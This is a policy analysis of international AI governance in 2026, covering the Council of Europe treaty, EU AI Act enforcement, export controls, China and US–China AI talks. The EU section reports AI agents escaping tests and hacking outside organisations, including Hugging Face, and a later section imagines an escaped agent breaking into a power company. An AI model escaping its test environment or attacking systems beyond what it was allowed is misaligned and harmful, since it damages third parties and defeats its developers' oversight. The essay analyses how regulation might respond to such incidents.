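The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have ways to assess and reduce risks, and ways for people to seek a remedy when an AI system has violated their rights. A government can apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine chose to do.

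By 15 June 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They included Canada, Japan and Israel as well as European states. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May, which counts towards the five ratifications but not towards the three required from Council of Europe members.

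The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows no date on which the convention takes effect for the EU, so it was evidently still short of ratifications. The convention takes effect at least three months after the last ratification it needs. If that ratification arrived on 10 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

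Under Article 3, governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence at all. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.

These exclusions leave much of the activity relevant to proliferation outside the treaty. Suppose an intelligence agency trains a model to break into computers and gives a copy to a foreign partner, which guards it badly, and criminals steal it. The agency's government could claim the national-security exclusion for both the training and the transfer, and would then owe the other parties no risk assessment or explanation under the treaty.

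Removing the exclusion would help only a little, because the treaty protects people from harmful uses of AI but has no licensing system for transfers. Resolution 1540 obliges governments to control transfers, but only for weapons of mass destruction, so the transfer of a military hacking model could fall outside both.

### The EU AI Act

#### Which models, and what their developers must do

The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American rule on model weights, so about 2,900 H100 chips could reach it in 100 days on the same assumptions. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to models below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk.

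Developers of these models have to:

- test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack

The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control among the risks. The rules cover any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt.

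The duty to prevent theft comes closest to a control on proliferation, since it applies before any copy is stolen. But the Act does not restrict which foreign customers a company may supply, and it excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes. European fines are also a weak deterrent to a developer with no business in Europe.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

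#### The planned investigations

The first large test of these powers comes from the summer's agent escapes, including the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI. Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies briefed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. In October, after consulting its panel of scientific experts, the Commission sent them formal requests for information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring.

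The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December, though it could wait until January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models still being tested. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports both positions). Bloomberg's sources suggest that the escapes could also be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

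The lawyers have a reasonable argument for a model that was not yet on sale, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes a planned trial, and these companies did not plan to attack anyone. The argument is much weaker for a model that customers were already using, because its developer must keep managing the risks after release. The cases may therefore depend on which models escaped.

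If the lawyers are right, the law has a serious gap, because a model can do harm, or thieves can copy it, months before its developer puts it on sale. A broad reading of the Act would close the gap quickly, but companies could challenge it in court. An amendment would take longer but make the law clearer.

#### American objections

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the investigations to raise tensions further. In September he called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

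American companies will bear much of the burden because they build most of the leading models. That is weak evidence of discrimination, since the same rules apply to Mistral, a French company. American officials would have stronger grounds to object if the Commission overlooked a similar incident at a European company, or if it demanded model details that those officials wanted to keep secret.

### Accepting each other's safety reports

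A developer operating on both sides of the Atlantic may have to report the same incident several times. Under mutual recognition, each government would accept a report that met the other's rules. The closest American comparison with the EU is at state level, where California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier developers.

| Law | Main size test | Deadline for reporting an incident |
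|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 10^25 training operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 training operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Usually 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over $500 million in revenue | 72 hours |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) is the source for the New York figures and California's 15-day deadline. A company could meet most of these deadlines by filing one report within two days. The laws' differing definitions of covered models and serious incidents are the harder problem. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's, so California might have no report for the EU to accept.

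California's law lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. It has no such provision for foreign rules, but legislators could write one. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Commission could accept such an audit as evidence and keep its own power to investigate.

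Governments could start with a shared form for incident reports, since a country can accept another's account of an incident without accepting its view that a model is safe. They would have to wait to accept each other's test results until their institutes can reproduce each other's scores. Hiroshima reports are a poor substitute for shared incident reports or test results, and the OECD says they are not equivalent to compliance with other frameworks.

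Britain and Canada have come closest to planning for recognition. In October 2026 they agreed to develop compatible AI security standards "to enable recognition", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The agreement does not say which reports or tests either country would accept. Britain has no dedicated AI law that requires safety reports, so it has little to offer the EU or California in exchange.

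## Whether a group without China can work

Some controls can work without China, depending on the item and on who is supposed to go without it. China trains AI models nearly as capable as the best American ones and lets anyone download many of them. It also has about a third of the world's DNA suppliers. Critics of a democratic bloc conclude from these facts that controls will fail if they leave China out.

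### Which controls need China

| Item | Who should go without it | Does the control work without China? |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | China's armed forces | Yes, until China can build enough of its own |
| AI chips | China's armed forces | Partly, if countries that rent out or resell chips cooperate |
| AI models skilled at hacking or biology | Criminals and terrorists | For a few months, until a Chinese company publishes a similar model |
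| Pathogens and laboratory equipment | States and groups seeking biological weapons | Partly, if China enforces similar controls of its own |
| Synthetic DNA | Terrorists and careless users | Partly, because a buyer can look for a Chinese supplier that does not screen |

Governments control chipmaking machines to keep them from China, so China's absence from the group is not a problem. For chips, the cooperation of third countries matters more than China's consent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Closing both routes could therefore deny China up to about 40% of the advanced computing power it would otherwise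 have had, without Beijing's agreement.

The objection is much stronger for AI models. A criminal who wants help with hacking does not care which country the model comes from. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese frontier models score about as well as leading Western ones on tests of dual-use biological ability, but have much less effective safeguards. If no Western developer let people download its models, the most capable downloadable models would be among the least protected. Allied controls could still give defenders a few months to prepare, as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos did.

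### Lewis's three conditions

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) argues that any AI agreement without China is "of limited value". Lewis sets three conditions for a meaningful agreement.

- The parties must see the same threat. American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War, and the Cuban Missile Crisis then gave them a common fear of nuclear war.
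- They must agree that the threat needs to be addressed. In August 2026 Lewis thought that China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, and that China believed it could manage them without pausing development.
- There must be few of them. Lewis would keep the talks out of the United Nations and would not let companies take part as equals of states, but expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want seats.

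A democratic bloc can meet the third condition, and perhaps the first two, among its own members, but not on China's behalf. Lewis's verdict therefore fits the subject of the article, an agreement to stop people misusing AI models. It applies poorly to chip controls, which do not depend on China sharing the bloc's fears.

The first condition may also be hard to meet before a disaster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that deadly AI mistakes would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Liao thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Working those out together would be a less harmful way to reach a common view of the threat than waiting for a crisis.

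Including China is also risky. Lewis warns that Beijing might negotiate to slow the United States down, and recalls that in talks on conventional arms China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A limit on the computing power used to train a model could similarly restrict American companies but not Chinese ones, because American companies have far more chips. Negotiators could check whether a proposed limit would also stop something that a Chinese company plans to do.

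Lewis is also doubtful about controls on biology, with or without China. Governments once considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. Inspectors can learn little from a distance. Lewis adds that such weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. That risk should deter most governments, but it is less likely to deter a terrorist who is willing to die.

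### Controls as bargaining chips

SIPRI objects more to how governments now use export controls than to China's absence from the groups. It says export controls traditionally apply to every destination and aim to stop the spread of weapons, while sanctions put pressure on one country to change its behaviour. If a control list names no country, governments outside the regimes can copy it without taking sides in a dispute. India and Mexico once suspected the regimes of blocking transfers of advanced technology, but both later joined at least one.

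Governments lose this advantage when they trade controls for something else. If the United States might drop a control in return for soybean purchases, its allies have less reason to adopt the same control. SIPRI reports that the Trump administration has used controls this way in trade talks with China.

China does much the same. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of critical minerals, first in response to American technology controls and later to tariffs. It used export controls against Japan after Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. It also restricted exports to certain European companies, officially for selling arms to Taiwan, but one day after the EU sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying Russia's arms industry. The disruption gave China a far more detailed picture of which foreign companies depend on its minerals.

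These cases show that controls aimed at China provoke retaliation. They are weaker evidence against bargaining over controls, because China began retaliating against the chip controls before the Trump administration started to trade them away. A bloc that kept its controls out of trade talks would probably still face some retaliation.

China can also be patient in responding. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced new limits on China's use of advanced chips abroad, and China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures. About a week later, China still extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China was having "some patience" but still had many options. The wider trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل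 قمة ميامي* (2026), so both governments can use their controls as leverage again within weeks.

### China's applications to the regimes

SIPRI suggests that members of the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement review China's applications to join. It admits this would be very difficult at present, but hopes that small steps might persuade China to bring its own controls closer to the common lists.

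It is unclear whether China ever applied to join Wassenaar. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post, in *Wassenaar Arrangement: Will China join or kill this 30-year-old weapon control club?* (2026), that China had never applied. China held five rounds of talks with Wassenaar, the last in 2008, which could explain why accounts differ. Both sources agree that China applied to the missile regime, in 2004, and that its members did not admit it. A 2015 Saferworld report found that Chinese policymakers were unlikely to try to join Wassenaar until the missile regime let them in.

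The Wassenaar members' stated reason for leaving China out was its record on proliferation. William Reinsch, then the American official in charge of export controls, told the Senate in 2000 that China was "not there yet" on international norms for arms sales and non-proliferation. But he also said that some members did not regard China as a target and wanted it to join, and that the most advanced industrial economies in the group saw it as a market rather than a threat.

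Giving China full membership would now do the other members more harm than good. China could veto new entries on Wassenaar's control lists, including entries on the chips and machines it is trying to buy. Russia has already used its veto to block new entries. China would also gain a veto if it joined the Australia Group, which might otherwise be a better place to start because China already belongs to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

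China could instead follow the Australia Group's lists as a unilateral adherent, like Kazakhstan, without gaining a vote on them. China already says it draws on the regimes' lists, and some of its drone controls come from the Wassenaar Arrangement's. Chinese leaders might find adherence humiliating, because China would be following rules it had no part in writing. Other governments could make adherence more attractive by consulting China's experts before they change the lists.

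### The American–Chinese talks

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to discuss AI directly. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI).

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposes an incident-alert system to Chinese officials in New York |
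| Late September | Trump and Xi agree to the channel and the dialogue in Washington |
| 10 November | Bessent outlines talks on testing models before release and keeping humans in control |
| 16 November | The United States tightens its controls on chips in third countries |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 14–15 December | They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami |

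*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September proposal left out chip controls. That omission probably helped the two sides agree. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives the White House's account of the agreement. The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

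An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government. If the company told US officials and they told their Chinese counterparts within hours, the Chinese officials would have a reason to wait before responding. They would still have to believe the explanation, so the channel would work better if the two governments had already agreed what evidence to send.

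The channel was not working by mid-November. The two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to people who spoke to Reuters, cited by VOA. They planned further talks on managing misuse of the technology. Bessent also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

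#### What came out of Shenzhen

The November meeting produced statements of intent. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

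VOA reports that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would at least have to define a major military action and decide whether an officer's two-second approval of a machine's recommendation counts as human involvement. The understanding is less specific and less open to outside checks than most of the declarations that democracies signed in the same autumn.

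It does suggest that Lewis's second condition is closer than it was in August, since both presidents now say they want to act on the risk. Trump's position remains uncertain. In Shenzhen he also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, although he might not count a deal between two governments as that.

Military contacts give some indication of what may follow. Officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2–3 November, and the two armed forces met in Shanghai later that month to reduce the risk of unsafe encounters. Progress towards an agreement on preventing accidents was still slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). An agreement on AI incidents could easily take longer, because they are newer and harder to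 define than the collisions and near-collisions of ships and aircraft, which have happened for decades.

None of this limits the spread of any technology. The talks with China therefore supplement allied controls but do not replace them, and each can hinder the other. On 16 November, when reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. China did not cancel the meeting over the declaration or the new chip rule, so at least for now it will talk to the United States while objecting to the American-led group.

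### Putting DNA screening on the agenda

ChinaTalk argues that the talks should cover DNA screening, and bases its case on a distinction between two kinds of cooperation. Contingent cooperation works only if both countries act together. In arms control, for example, a country that disarms while its rival cheats ends up weaker. In demonstrated cooperation, each country does something it already wants to do and shows the other that it has done it, which builds trust over time.

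Suppose, for illustration, that screening costs a country 1 and prevents harm worth 3 to it, even if the other country does nothing. The country then gains 2 by acting alone. By contrast, in the game between two suppliers of chipmaking machines, a supplier that restricted sales alone lost 3.

The benefit of screening alone depends on who the buyers are. A careless student will probably give up after a local supplier refuses an order, while a determined terrorist will try a supplier abroad. If most of the danger came from determined buyers, the benefit could fall below 1, and each country would have a reason to wait for the other. ChinaTalk's argument is therefore only partly right, but screening still needs much less trust than a limit on weapons, because outsiders can check suppliers by placing test orders but cannot inspect a missile base without permission.

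China has its own reasons to act. Its leaders do not want another pandemic to start there, and according to ChinaTalk, parts of its Biosecurity Law could already be read as calling for screening. The state also has extensive identity-checking systems, which would help with the hardest part of screening. Screening was not among the topics Bessent outlined on 10 November, but the planned talks on misuse could include it.

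### Countries outside the groups

Governments outside the supplier groups often see them as a way of keeping technology from poorer or rival countries. The dispute over transfers under the Biological Weapons Convention involves the same complaint. The South China Morning Post reports that people in China regard Wassenaar as hostile and humiliating, and that the arrangement has spurred the country's drive for self-reliance in military technology. In 2022 China's foreign ministry accused certain countries of trying to turn the existing regimes into "a new COCOM" and complained that the regimes were not inclusive or transparent enough. China's record weakens its complaint about transparency, since SIPRI notes that other governments have accused it of failing to explain its mineral controls.

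Countries that are not the target of the controls have a stronger grievance. The American rule of 16 November requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. The rule covers Singapore even though it had joined an American-led group the day before by signing the San Francisco Declaration.

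The rule has a sound purpose, because Chinese companies rent chips in such countries. But it gives local companies no published way to earn the same exemption, for instance by checking their customers and letting auditors in. This gives them a reason to buy Chinese chips once these are good enough. Trump added to the uncertainty on 20 November by saying that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

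### Trading chips for safeguards

A group could let outsiders join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept international safeguards. Under the agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard. A new international agency would set the standard and check compliance.

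Countries would join to get the chips. Belfield argues that buyers who are refused chips cannot rely on a stockpile, because chips go out of date quickly. If the best chips doubled in speed every two years, a country cut off for four years would have chips a quarter as fast as those its competitors were buying.

Verification would develop in stages.

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records every sale. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
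2. Suppliers document who holds the chips at each point, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chips carry security features that could, for example, confirm their location or limit how many of them work together.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part.

The chip supply chain suits such a plan. Many of its steps involve only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The restricted chips would be less than 1% of high-end chips, so most trade would continue.

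Belfield would start with American allies, because tension between the US and China, China's objections to the chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage make China unlikely to join early. It could join later if inspectors could verify its assurances. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a precedent, since it was formed in 1975 and China joined in the 2000s. But China later used its membership to keep India out, so admitting it to a new group could carry a similar risk.

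The fourth stage is the weakest, because withholding chips pressures a country only if it has no acceptable alternative. Belfield judged in 2024 that a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. Bessent also thinks China is many years behind, yet he reported in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence, as China tried to build its own. China is unlikely to admit inspectors in exchange for chips if it shows little interest in chips that come without inspectors. A more advanced chip might tempt it, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years anyway.

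The offer should work better on countries without a chip industry, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They might resent it, as critics of the nuclear treaty resent that it lets only some countries have the bomb. The United States has also negotiated chip sales with Gulf monarchies already, which leaves less to offer in return for safeguards.

Washington would have to accept inspection too, and the agency would spend much of its time at American data centres. American drug companies once lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield would have inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring features. That would protect most secrets, but the current administration might reject even this limited outside oversight.

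### Starting like Wassenaar

A looser regime could begin as Wassenaar did, with common thresholds that each government applies under its own law, and add stricter duties later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes many of the parts such a regime would need. It names Wassenaar as one of its models, along with the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes, but has the more drastic goal of enabling governments to stop any training run above an agreed amount of computing power.

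One proposal divides the work into governance, enforcement and verification, and compares it to income tax. Governments first set the rules, as a tax code does. They then enforce those rules, partly in advance by licensing chips and checking customers, much as employers withhold tax from wages. Fines and seizures follow when the rules are broken. Auditors review supply chains and computer logs, as tax inspectors review accounts. In a staged regime, members could agree the rules first, start checking customers a few years later, and only then admit foreign auditors. Chips that stop working without a valid licence would come last, because the technology is not ready.

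Countries would have a reason to join, because membership would require little of them at first and would let them help set the thresholds. China might find this more acceptable than a scheme in which others decide whether it deserves chips. In the early years, governments would verify compliance by taking each other's word and checking it as far as they could against sales records and intelligence.

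The weakest step is the move from voluntary rules to binding ones. Each tighter rule would need the consent of the governments it would bind, and a country that joined because membership required little has a strong reason to refuse. Wassenaar has not adopted binding rules in thirty years, even to stop members from approving exports that other members have denied.

The thresholds would also need constant revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, below a limit of 2 × 10^25. A single veto of a revision could therefore make the whole regime obsolete.

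Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limits. They point out that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval. Founding members could write a similar power into the regime before admitting anyone else. China would be less likely to join on those terms, but if it did, it could not block later changes the way Russia has at Wassenaar.
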